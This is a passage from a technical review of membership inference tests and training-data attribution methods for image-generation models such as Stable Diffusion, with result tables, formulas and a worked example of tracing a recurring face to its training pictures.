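| PFAMI | 20.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| GSA (first version) | 85.9% | 9.7% | 70.2% | 27.0% |
| Blind classifier | 90.0% | 11.6% | 45.9% | 39.4% |

When the comparison images came from MS-COCO, PIA identified 855 of the 2,500 members. When they came from LAION, it identified 31 and wrongly flagged 22 non-members. The other two error-based tests did no better. Liang and You suggest that the random noise added during the test affects the error more than membership does.

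The gradient test kept more of its power and outperformed the blind classifier on the LAION pictures. Some of that advantage may reflect a real trace of training, but the non-members came from a LAION collection with translated captions, so differences in the captions could also have helped. Across the study's three more realistic comparisons, the two versions of GSA wrongly flagged between about 10% and 43% of non-members, which is far too many for a flag to serve as evidence that the model was trained on a particular picture.

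This also makes the 92% score for structural similarity hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues took all their non-members from MS-COCO. The basic test scored 77% in their study, but it scores about 53% on a later version of Stable Diffusion when members and non-members both come from LAION. The score for structural similarity may fall less, but a comparison with MS-COCO can't show whether it would.

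### SD-MIA and the closed models

That 53% comes from Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*. Their own test, SD-MIA, changes the caption instead of the picture. They reason that if a model trained on a picture, slightly different captions should still produce something close to it, whereas the results for a new picture should resemble it less as the caption changes. The test only requires entering prompts and viewing the results, so it can run on commercial generators.

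SD-MIA uses a language model to rewrite the candidate image's caption in three ways, changing the wording, the style or the subject. The generator makes ten pictures from each rewritten caption. SD-MIA then scores how closely they resemble the candidate, using embeddings of the pictures and of machine-written descriptions of them. It keeps only the highest scores, because the generator won't reproduce even a memorised picture every time, and compares the result with the score for the original caption.

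On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SD-MIA had an AUC of 66.23% with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 66.12% with one member to ten non-members. Qi and colleagues present this as a sign of robustness, but AUC is based on comparing one member with one non-member at a time, so changing the proportions shouldn't affect it much. SD-MIA improves on earlier tests, and it matters that it does so without access to the model's internals. However, in the balanced test it detected only 15.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%.

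The evidence is harder to assess for newer models. Qi and colleagues built a second collection, with members from LAION and non-members from photographs posted on Flickr in 2025 or later. They report that SD-MIA beat an earlier prompt-only method on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. But they give no evidence that these models trained on the LAION pictures, so the members are only presumed. A high score could also reflect other differences between older web pictures and recent Flickr photographs.

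They filtered the collection to make the two groups alike, and a simple classifier could barely tell their embeddings apart. Yet the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 on the same collection suggest that a difference remained. SD-MIA scored 67%, but SecMI scored 35%. A test that detects nothing should score about 50%, so SecMI was consistently ranking the Flickr photographs as the more likely members. Whatever difference causes this may also affect SD-MIA's score.

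### What a flag is worth

If few of the candidate images were in the training data, most of the images that even a decent test flags will be false positives. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) made this objection to tests on other kinds of model, for which published results often left out the false-positive rate.

Say an investigator collects 1,000 pictures that resemble a motif, and 50 of them were in the training set. The test flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members:

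| | In the training set | Not in the training set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 47.5 | 940.5 | 988 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

On average, about 2.5 of the 12 flags (21%) are correct. The test misses 95% of the members. An unflagged picture has a 4.8% chance of being a member, compared with 5% before the test, so a negative result is very weak evidence that the model didn't see the picture.

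The general rule is

$$\text{odds after a flag} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of members flagged}}{\text{share of non-members flagged}}.$$

Here the fraction is 5, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into 5 to 19. If the investigator already had good reason to put the chance that a picture was in the training set at 50%, the same flag would raise it to 83%. The fraction is about 3 for SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and about 1.4 for PIA on the matched LAION pictures. Flags like these can help investigators decide which candidates to examine first, but they shouldn't settle whether a picture was in the training set.

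### The dispute over proof

The calculation assumes that the investigator knows the false-positive rate. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that outsiders, such as an artist or publisher trying to convince a judge, can't establish this rate for a large commercial model. The relevant rate is the chance that the test would flag this particular picture if the developer had trained the same model without it. Measuring it would mean retraining the model without the picture, probably many times, on data that outsiders don't have.

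The usual substitute is to estimate the test's false-positive rate on pictures known to be absent from the training set, such as ones published after the developer collected the data. But newer pictures differ from older ones, the same problem that affected the MS-COCO comparisons. Even perfectly matched pictures may not be enough. For example, half of all models trained without the candidate might happen to have a low error on it, while all of them have a high error on every comparison picture. The false-positive rate measured on the comparison pictures would then be zero, but the true rate for the candidate would be one half.

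Choosing pictures from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the mismatch but only helps with candidates from that period. It may also fail because a developer who names an April cut-off could have collected some websites a year earlier.

Another workaround compares a published work with drafts that its creator never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a work changes the rest of the training data. In their thought experiment, J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it, because it learned the name from reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction. Similarly, even if a developer removed a well-known photograph from the training data, the model could have learned its composition from posters,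 parodies and imitations.

The main way to compensate for the weakness of these tests is to examine whole sets of pictures. Qi and colleagues report that SD-MIA could tell training sets from other sets with an AUC above 95% when each set had 30 pictures. Averaging should produce roughly this improvement. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 66% means that members score about 0.58 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. Averaging 30 independent scores makes the curves narrower by a factor of $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$. The same gap then equals 3.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of about 99%.

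A set test could suit a motif whose suspected source is a series, such as 30 photographs of one model from the same shoot. But it needs a comparison set, and averaging also magnifies any unrelated difference between the two sets. If they differed by only 0.1 standard deviations because one photographer used softer lighting, the AUC would be about 53% on single pictures, which is easy to overlook, but about 99% with 1,000 pictures in each set.

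Set tests solve the problem of a weak signal, but they don't supply the missing model trained without the pictures. Zhang and colleagues apply their objection to collections as well as single items. The objection seems right when such a result is called proof, but someone who is curious about a motif can accept weaker evidence than a court, provided that they report it as weaker.

Zhang and colleagues accept some methods as sound. In one, a photographer hides one of 1,000 randomly chosen patterns in a picture before publishing it, and later checks how the model ranks all 1,000. If the model never trained on the picture, and the pattern had no effect on anything else online, the true pattern has at most a 1% chance of being among the top ten. Watermarks work on a similar principle. Both must be added to the picture before the model is trained, so they can't be used to trace a figure such as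 Loab.

That leaves extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the candidate image. The chance of a false match is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of pictures that could plausibly have come out instead. A match on a plain face against a grey background therefore proves less than a match on a cluttered room with every object in the same place, which has an enormous number of alternatives. Zhang and colleagues see a legitimate use for membership inference in narrowing a long list of candidates to the few worth checking with more intensive methods.

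### A motif is not an image

Membership inference tests one particular picture, not a whole motif. Testing a generated picture of the motif does not solve this, because the model made that picture and would probably predict the noise in it well whether or not the training set contained anything similar. A low error, which would normally suggest membership, would therefore not be evidence of it here.

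Testing a real photograph avoids this problem, but Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag pictures that the model never trained on if they closely resemble ones that it did. They conclude that the tests can identify a group of similar items that the model has memorised, but can't reliably show which of them were in the training set. This is a serious defect in a copyright case, but it matters less for a motif, because the investigator mostly wants to know whether the model learned from pictures of that kind. A positive result still can't show how many such pictures there were.

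Even when a test correctly finds that a photograph was not in the training set, the set may contain a crop of it or the next frame from the same shoot.

Showing that a picture was in the training set does not show that it influenced the output, which takes a different kind of test. Suppose Stable Diffusion's training set contained 10,000 photographs of older women with red cheeks. A perfect membership test would identify all 10,000, but the investigator would still not know which of them, if any, had shaped the face that keeps appearing.

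## Estimating which training images shaped an output

Data attribution means estimating how much each training picture contributed to a given output. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a counterfactual definition, under which a set of training pictures influenced an output if a model trained without them would no longer produce it. Most other work in the field uses a similar definition. By this standard, a photograph that looks just like a recurring face may have contributed far less to it than a picture that looks quite different.

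The direct test is to remove some training images, retrain the model from scratch, and generate with the original prompt and seed. This can work because diffusion models are consistent from one training run to the next. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, removed a random 40% of the training images, retrained, and got very similar outputs from the same seeds. If removing a chosen set of the same size changes an output far more, those images probably helped shape it.

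The obstacle is that testing every picture in a set of 100,000 takes 100,000 retrainings. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that retrain on a sample of subsets typically still need tens of thousands. Leaving out whole classes instead of single pictures is also slow. In *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026), leaving out each of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a research collection of tiny pictures, took about 207 hours of computing.

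Removing pictures one at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a training set contains two copies of a portrait, and the model reproduces it. Removing just one copy changes nothing because the other remains, so neither copy seems to have any influence, even though removing both would stop the model from reproducing the portrait.

Another difficulty is that training twice on the same data gives different models, because the starting weights and the order of the pictures vary by chance. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose measuring how a picture shifts the whole distribution of outputs across training runs. Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray (2025) warn in *f-INE* that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. This is compatible with the consistent images that Serrà's team found, since an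 output can stay stable while the tiny contributions of single pictures vary.

### Influence functions and projected gradients

Influence functions are the classic way to estimate a training picture's effect on an output without retraining the model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to Frank Hampel's 1974 work on robust statistics. The method calculates how the output would change if one picture counted very slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of removing it.

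Like the membership test GSA, the calculation uses gradients, which list how fast the error on a picture changes with each of the network's weights. It also uses the Hessian $H$, a matrix that describes how the gradient of the total training error itself changes. Giving a training picture $z_i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training moves the network's weights by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$. In a set of $n$ pictures, removing one corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the error on the output $\hat{x}$ should rise by about

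$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(\hat{x})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i).$$

The result is large if learning from the training image and learning from the output would change the weights in similar ways. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same approximation to trace robots' behaviour to their training data.

The approximation can be close, as a small example shows. Suppose the "model" is the average of ten numbers, one of the numbers is 14, and the average is 5. The formula predicts that removing the 14 will lower the average by $(14 - 5)/10 = 0.9$. The actual drop is 1, because the other nine numbers average 4.

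Influence functions are much harder to apply to image generators. For Rombach et al.'s 1.45-billion-parameter model, the Hessian would have about $2 \times 10^{18}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The theory also assumes that training has reached a local minimum of the error, which is rarely true of large models. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) cites evidence that influence functions for deep networks are brittle, changing with the network's settings. It proposes computing a training image's influence on the generated samples without first estimating its influence on the weights.

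The simplest gradient method, TracIn, drops the Hessian and in its common form just multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, note that this treats all the network's weights as equally informative. TRAK, a widely used successor, puts back a rough stand-in for the Hessian:

$$\tau(\hat{x}, z_i) = \phi(\hat{x})^\top \left(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \phi(z_i), \qquad \phi(z) = P^\top \nabla L(z)$$

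The random matrix $P$ shortens each gradient to a manageable length, such as the 16,384 numbers Serrà's team used in its comparisons. This roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, but it loses some information. The table $\Phi$ holds the shortened gradients of all the training pictures, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the inversion stable.

Journey-TRAK adapts TRAK, which was designed mainly for models that classify things, to the many denoising steps of a diffusion model. D-TRAK changes the quantity whose gradient it takes, replacing the training error with the squared size of the network's output. This is odd in theory, because training doesn't try to make the output larger or smaller, but it tends to work better than using the training error. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) tried several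 such quantities while keeping the rest of their own method fixed. They preferred the sum of the network's outputs. Using the squared size instead lowered accuracy by 2.5%, and using the training error lowered it by 9.3%.

Researchers often evaluate these methods with the linear datamodeling score. They train models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's error on an output by adding up the attribution scores of the pictures in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual errors. It tests whether the attribution scores are right on average over random subsets, whereas someone tracing a motif mainly wants to know whether removing the highest-scoring pictures would make the motif go away.

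### Unlearning the output

Attribution by unlearning, or AbU, turns the problem around. Instead of removing training pictures and checking the output, it makes the model unlearn the output and checks which training pictures the model has become worse at. Wang and some of the same colleagues had introduced it in 2024, and their 2025 paper gives the two steps as

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N} F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat{x}, \theta), \qquad \tau(\hat{x}, z_i) = L(z_i, \theta') - L(z_i, \theta).$$

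Because of the plus sign, the change to the weights $\theta$ raises the error on the output, by an amount that depends on the step size $\alpha$ and the number of training pictures $N$. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how much the model's abilities depend on each weight, and its inverse directs more of the change to weights that matter less. If the error on a training portrait then rises from 0.110 to 0.125 and the error on a landscape from 0.240 to 0.241, the portrait scores 0.015 and the landscape 0.001.

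The reversal is easy to justify for small steps. Unlearning the output $\hat{x}$ raises the error on the training picture $z_i$ by about $\frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla L(z_i)^\top F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat{x})$, and swapping $z_i$ and $\hat{x}$ gives the same number. Unlearning the training picture should therefore raise the error on the output by about as much. This symmetry needn't hold for larger steps. Serrà and colleagues add that the reversed test doesn't establish that the training picture caused the output, although earlier experiments found that the effects in the two directions were correlated.

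One unlearning step replaces thousands of retrainings, but the program must then measure the error on every training picture, using many noise samples for each. For a set of 100,000 pictures, measuring the error takes over two hours per output.

### The fast method and its test by retraining

Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding to approximate the slow method's results. They generated 5,000 pictures with a model trained on 100,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. For each, they took the 10,000 training pictures with the closest DINO embeddings and ranked them with AbU+, a version of AbU with a better approximation of $F$, which gave 50 million ranks in total. They then trained a small network to adjust existing embeddings of pictures and captions so that the similarity between an output and a training picture predicted that picture's rank. With the adjusted embeddings, attributing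 an output requires only a nearest-neighbour search.

They tested the rankings against the counterfactual definition. For each of 110 outputs, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 pictures that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch, and measured how much its error in predicting the noise in the output increased. This required 330 retrained models per method. The table gives the increase in error, multiplied by 1,000.

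| How the removed pictures were chosen | Time per output | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | none | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| CLIP look-alikes | 10.3 ms | 4.18 | 4.69 | 6.44 |
| DINO look-alikes | 11.6 ms | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 |
| TRAK | 3.76 min | 5.18 | 5.77 | 7.05 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.44 | 6.60 | 9.59 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 h | 5.83 | 7.13 | 10.70 |
| Fast method | 18.7 ms | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |

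Removing random training pictures raises the error by about 3.5, whether 500 or 4,000 are removed. This increase probably comes from retraining itself, since the original model made the generated picture and any other model will fit it slightly worse. It is therefore fairer to measure each method against random removal. With 500 pictures removed, DINO look-alikes raise the error by 1.25 more than random removal does, the fast method by 1.77 more and AbU+ by 2.32 more. Look-alikes thus have a little over half the effect of the best method, and the fast method about three-quarters.

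The fast method's lead over DINO is smaller when measured by how much the pictures change. When 1,000 images were removed, the regenerated pictures' pixels changed by almost the same amount with both methods. D-TRAK changed the pixels slightly more than AbU+ did. A higher error doesn't guarantee a different picture, an objection Liu and colleagues raise against most attribution methods. Investigators should therefore regenerate the motif and look at it as well as measure the error.

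### Why the evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion

Wang's team also applied the fast method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They could test only whether it predicted the AbU+ rankings, because repeatedly retraining such a large model would take too much computation. They did not check whether removing the top-ranked images from the training data changed the outputs.

The reference rankings were also incomplete. Running AbU+ on all of LAION-400M would have taken too much computation, so each output's ranking covered only the 100,000 pictures with the closest CLIP embeddings, or about one in 4,000. The rankings therefore left out any influential picture whose embedding was farther from the output's. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B rather than LAION-400M, so even a high-ranking picture may not have been in its training data.

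When tracing a motif, the biggest concern is probably the role of captions. On MSCOCO, the fast method predicted the rankings well from adjusted image embeddings alone. On Stable Diffusion, it needed caption embeddings to do so, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that AbU+ scores for that model follow caption similarity. If the prompt "a quiet library" keeps producing the same woman, the top-ranked training images could be ones with captions about libraries, with little connection to her face.

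The method also returns only ranks, which don't show whether an output had one main source. If one training portrait accounts for most of the influence on one output, and a million portraits share the influence on another almost equally, both searches still return a first, second and third picture. This matters because there is some evidence that single pictures have less influence as training sets grow. An investigator would need the underlying scores or a removal test to tell the two cases apart.

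### The newest methods, and a dispute about unlearning

A 2026 study by Serrà and colleagues raised doubts about AbU itself. They attributed 20 outputs at a time, removed the 2% of training pictures ranked most influential for each (up to 40% of the training set in total), retrained the model, and regenerated the outputs with the same seeds. They then compared the changes with those caused by removing pictures at random. The AUC here is the chance that a picture regenerated after random removal resembles its original more closely than one regenerated after targeted removal, so 50% would mean that AbU did no better than random. AbU scored 55% on CIFAR-10, 51% on the painting collection ArtBench-10, and 53% on MS-COCO.

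Their own method, MUCS, scored 90%, 84% and 76%. It also makes the model unlearn the output, with three main changes:

- While raising the error on the output, it keeps training on the ordinary pictures, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities.
- It stops once the error on the output is close to that of an untrained network.
- It measures the error on each training picture with the same noise before and after unlearning, and divides the change by the sum of the two errors.

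Using the same noise before and after unlearning matters most. A picture's error might be 0.20 with one sample of noise and 0.26 with another, which would hide a change of 0.001 caused by unlearning. When Serrà's team used different noise for the two measurements, MUCS's score on MS-COCO fell from 76% to about 61%. AbU doesn't share the noise, which may explain much of its poor result.

This result is still hard to reconcile with Wang's tests, in which even the original AbU did far better than random removal. Wang's model was a text-to-image model for ordinary photographs, while Serrà's produced pictures at most 64 pixels wide. Serrà's team also wrote their own version of AbU and tuned its settings only on CIFAR-10. AbU seems to work in some conditions and fail in others, so anyone using it on a new model needs random removal as a control. Because the fast method was trained on AbU+'s results,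 it will reproduce their errors.

The method that Liu's team published in September 2026, called TID, estimates how much the model's predictions near the output would change without a given training picture:

$$\tau(z_i;\hat{x}) = \mathbb{E}\left[w_\sigma\left\|F_\theta(\hat{x}_\sigma) - F_{\theta\setminus i}(\hat{x}_\sigma)\right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}_\sigma$ is the output with noise added, $F_\theta$ is the model's prediction, $F_{\theta\setminus i}$ is the prediction of a model trained without picture $i$, and $w_\sigma$ is a weight for each noise level. TID approximates the difference between the two predictions with gradients instead of retraining. Because the formula squares this difference, a training picture that pushed the model away from the output can score as highly as one that pushed it towards the output. A faster version, TIDE, is trained to predict TID's rankings from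 the generator's internal activity and takes milliseconds per output.

The team repeated Serrà's test with these results (average AUC, in per cent):

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP look-alikes | 61 | 59 | 70 |
| DINO look-alikes | 63 | 57 | 73 |
| D-TRAK | 67 | 72 | 71 |
| MUCS | 87 | 85 | 74 |
| TID | 84 | 89 | 78 |
| TIDE | 86 | 85 | 75 |

Look-alike searches work badly on paintings but surprisingly well on captioned photographs. On MS-COCO, the look-alike method DINO is within a few points of the best methods, and it did slightly better than TID when regenerated pictures were compared using CLIP. An investigator with an ordinary photographic motif and a small budget could therefore reasonably start with a look-alike search and keep the expensive methods for motifs defined by style.

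Serrà, Murata and Liu all worked with colleagues at Sony, and their teams overlap, so their results aren't fully independent confirmations. None of the teams has tested a method by retraining a generator the size of Stable Diffusion from scratch.

### Attributing one part of a picture

Most of these methods attribute an output as a whole. If a woman recurs in different settings, the scores for a picture of her in a kitchen will combine each training picture's influence on her face with its influence on the kitchen. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) therefore estimates how much each training picture contributed to a chosen feature, such as a style or an object. Its tests use synthetic pictures, celebrity faces and an existing retrieval-based benchmark.

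Li and colleagues trace an output's subject, style and background separately, using gradients from different parts of the network. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 600 pictures, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They then generated combinations, such as a Pokémon character in a certain style on a beach. For each element of an output, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training pictures came from the right group of 20. The best layers to use differed by element, with earlier layers tending to be best for style, for example, and certain attention layers best for backgrounds.

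The method multiplies the gradient from each part of the network by a learned weight. Because the true attribution scores are unknown, it starts from an existing method's ranking, provisionally treats the top pictures as correct, and adjusts the weights to make those pictures stand out more. This can sharpen a roughly correct ranking, but it could also reinforce a wrong one. The test with 600 pictures has a similar limit, because it assumes that the 20 beach pictures supplied the beach, even though Stable Diffusion had already been trained on many pictures of beaches before the fine-tuning.

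*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (October 2026) takes up the same problem. One of its test sets has blue triangles, blue circles and red circles for training, but no red triangles. A whole-picture score for a generated red triangle can't show whether a training picture contributed the colour or the shape. With separate scores for each, the colour could be traced to the red circles and the shape to the blue triangles. The paper proves an exact result about removing training pictures, but only for a simplified stand-in for the generator, and it describes retraining as a useful further check.

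All the gradient and unlearning methods require the model's weights, which rules out Midjourney and most other commercial generators. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by comparing small patches of the output with patches of the training pictures. Their method has four steps:

1. Add noise to the generated picture and cut out a small patch around each pixel.
2. Compare each patch $x$ with every training patch $u$, and give $u$ the weight

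$$\frac{\exp\left(-\|x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,u\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)}{\sum_v \exp\left(-\|x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v\|^2/2(1-\bar\alpha_t)\right)},$$

   where $v$ runs over all the training patches.

3. For each training picture, add up the weights of its best-matching patches over the whole output.
4. Average the totals over several noise levels. A refined version also compares smaller copies of the patches, to capture larger shapes.

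The formula comes from a theory of how an ideal denoiser limited to small areas of the image would behave. The weights for each output patch add up to 1. If there were only two training patches, with squared distances of 2 and 4, and $2(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ were 1, the closer patch would get 88% of the weight and the other 12%. The weight for a patch of plain wall would spread across many training pictures, while nearly all the weight for an unusual earring might fall on a single picture.

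This suits motifs well, because an investigator can add up the weights for the face alone and ignore the rest of the picture. Zhao's team report that the method performs nearly as well as gradient-based ones and clearly better than earlier methods that don't use the model. However, it still requires the training pictures, and it gives the same scores for every model trained on them, so if post-training made a face common, the scores won't reflect that.

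*FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) also works without the model's weights. It combines image similarity with a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who painted a picture and who taught the painter. It gives extra weight to distinctive pictures so that generic ones don't fill the top of the ranking. On ArtBench, it outperformed ordinary similarity searches. The graph relies on records from WikiArt, Wikipedia and DBpedia, which few of the anonymous web pictures in LAION would have. The ranking may also reflect art history rather than influence on the model, since a painter's teacher may rank higher without having contributed anything to the output.

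### Removing a whole group

When people ask where a motif came from, they usually mean a kind of picture, such as medical photographs or a certain illustrator's work, so the natural test is to remove the whole group. Adding up the scores of its members isn't enough, as the two copies of the portrait show: each scores zero, but together they are essential. Murata and colleagues define the influence of a group $k$ as

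$$\text{ELBO}(\hat{x};\ \text{full model}) - \text{ELBO}(\hat{x};\ \text{model trained without group } k).$$

The ELBO is a lower bound on the log probability a model assigns to a picture. If the full model's ELBO for an output is clearly higher than that of the model without the group, the full model accounts for the output better.

Murata's method, GUDA, approximates the second model by making the full model unlearn the group. To unlearn an artistic style, for instance, it trains the model to respond to prompts for that style as the original model would respond to prompts for the same content in another style. It also keeps the model's predictions for the remaining pictures close to the original ones. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the whole procedure took about two hours, roughly a hundredth of the time retraining took.

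GUDA's estimates were then compared with the results of actually removing images and retraining. On CIFAR-10, GUDA picked the same most influential class as retraining for 73% of outputs, compared with 72% for DAS (a later relative of D-TRAK) and 66% for CLIP similarity. With 16 styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, GUDA picked the same style as retraining for only 46% of outputs, compared with 34% for CLIP similarity and 5% for the 2024 version of AbU, which is about what guessing would give.

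The styles test was also limited because it left a style out of only the fine-tuning data. The comparison models all started from the finished Stable Diffusion 1.5, so they still had anything that model had learned about the style from the web.

### Tracing a recurring face across 50 seeds

Suppose an image model given the prompt "a quiet library" produces the same woman's face in 40 of 50 pictures. The model's weights are open, it was trained on a public set of a million pictures, and the investigator can retrain it several times. The numbers in this example are invented.

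1. Save the prompt, settings and all 50 seeds. Generate more pictures until there are also 40 without the face, which at this rate takes about 150 more seeds.
2. Attribute each of the 80 pictures with a method such as MUCS or TID, using the same noise throughout. If a method for single features is available, apply it to the face.
3. List the 1,000 training pictures with the highest scores for each output. By chance, a training picture would appear in 0.04 of the 40 lists for the face on average.
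4. Keep the training pictures that appear in at least 20 of those lists and in no more than four of the 40 lists for pictures without the face. The second condition removes pictures that mainly taught the model about libraries.
5. Search for near-copies of the remaining pictures and add them to the group. Say this brings it from 1,800 to 2,400.
6. Retrain the model without the group, and train several comparison models.
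7. Generate 200 pictures with new seeds from each model, and have two people who don't know which model made them count the face.

The new seeds in the last step matter because the investigator chose the group to fit the first 50. The old seeds are still useful for checking side by side whether the face disappeared from a picture that otherwise stayed the same.

| Training set | Pictures with the face, out of 200 |
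|---|---|
| Complete set, trained again | 158 |
| Without 2,400 random pictures | 161 |
| Without 2,400 other portraits of women | 149 |
| Without the 2,400 closest look-alikes | 96 |
| Without the attributed group | 34 |

The share is 17% after removing the attributed group, compared with about 75% after removing the other portraits. The difference is 57.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 8. That margin covers only random variation between seeds, so the investigator should train at least the most important models two or three times. The comparison with the other portraits shows that the model didn't just become worse at drawing women. Removing the look-alikes also had some effect, but the attributed group must include important pictures that the look-alike search missed.

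These results would be strong evidence that the group as a whole is largely responsible for the face. They wouldn't show that any one of the 2,400 pictures was necessary, or that the model copied any of them. The 34 remaining faces suggest that other training pictures also contribute to the motif. The investigator could look for them by running the attribution again on the retrained model.

If every row had come out near 155, the attribution method might have identified the wrong pictures, or so many other pictures might contribute to the face that removing 2,400 makes no difference. Removing larger groups, such as 10,000 and then 50,000 pictures, would help distinguish between these two explanations. The face could also come from the text encoder, because retraining the generator doesn't change the associations that CLIP learned.

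For a model as large as Stable Diffusion, the investigator would have to use unlearning instead of retraining, as in GUDA. This weakens the evidence, because unlearning a group can leave traces of it behind or damage the model's ability to generate other things. The investigator should also generate libraries without people, portraits of men and a few unrelated scenes. If those get worse too, the woman's face may have disappeared only because unlearning damaged the model.

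## Why some outputs have no single source

An attribution method always ranks some training picture first, even if the output would have looked the same without it. In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, Dai and Gifford (2024) built generators that could check for this without retraining, by removing one source at a time. A source was a single picture or, in some tests, all the pictures by one artist or of one celebrity.

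### Switching off one source

Their generator is an ensemble, a set of diffusion models that make each picture together:

1. Assign each source to its own combination of models. All the combinations have the same size.
2. Train each model only on its assigned sources.
3. To make a picture, have every model guess the noise at each step and use the average of the guesses.
4. To remove a source, switch off every model that trained on it and generate again from the same starting noise.

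For example, four models are enough for six pictures if each picture goes to two of them:

| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

Removing picture A means switching off models 1 and 2. Models 3 and 4 never trained on A, so it can't influence their output, and together they trained on every other picture. Another picture could be removed with A only if it had the same combination of models, which step 1 rules out. With 22 models and 11 per source, there are 705,432 possible combinations, so 22 training runs can replace several hundred thousand.

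Dai and Gifford then measure how far an output can move when one source disappears. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius:

$$r(y) = \max_i \|y - y_{-i}\|$$

Here $y$ is the output and $y_{-i}$ is the picture that the same noise produces when the generator is trained without source $i$. If the radius is zero, the output is unattributable, because leaving any one source out of training gives exactly the same picture.

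The researchers trained 23 ensembles on handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs, celebrity faces and paintings, with between 256 and 162,770 pictures each. The radius shrank as the training sets grew. The trend was very clear when they compared pictures pixel by pixel. It was weaker with measures closer to human perception, and with two of the four, the trend could have been due to chance.

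In small training sets, removing the picture most similar to an output tended to change the output more than removing most other pictures did. In larger sets, the effect was hardly different from that of removing a random picture. Some outputs of the ensemble trained on 8,192 digits had very close matches in the training set but did not visibly change when the match was removed.

Removing a source is unlikely to leave an image exactly unchanged when pixels can take any shade, so Dai and Gifford tested for this in a separate ensemble that drew digits in pure black and white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever source they removed. To save computing time, they had sorted the 59,984 training digits into 190 groups of about 316 and treated each group as one source. This made it harder for a generated digit to stay unchanged, because each removal took away hundreds of training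 digits. But each of the 20 models had trained on only about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off about two models and left most of the ensemble intact.

In most of the other ensembles, removing a source also switched off half the models, so the measured change reflects both losses. A large radius is therefore hard to interpret, but a small one is quite convincing, since the picture barely changed even with half the models gone. Averaging also smooths out the peculiarities of each model, so a single large network might depend more on particular pictures than an ensemble does.

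To check that ensembles behave like ordinary models, Dai and Gifford retrained a model 384 times, leaving out a different picture each time. For each of 1,024 outputs, they compared the eight training pictures that looked most like it with the eight whose removal changed it most. The two lists shared at least one picture for 283 outputs with retraining and 272 with an ensemble, compared with about 159 expected by chance. The similar results are reassuring, but the test covered only tiny training sets.

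Extending the trend to 100 million pictures gives an average radius of about 7 for a colour picture 256 pixels square. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly, each value changes by about 1.6% of the brightness range. Few people would notice it. However, 100 million is about 600 times the size of the largest set in the study, and some pictures may be far from the average.

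The method also removes only one source at a time. If a training set contains many duplicates of a picture and each counts as a separate source, the method could label even an exact copy of that picture unattributable. A zero radius rules out dependence on any one source, but the output may still be unoriginal.

### Models with no training picture in common

A more drastic test replaces the whole training set. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and split it into two sets with no pictures in common. They trained one model on each set, then had both generate images from the same starting noise.

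| Pictures in each set | What the two models produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training pictures |
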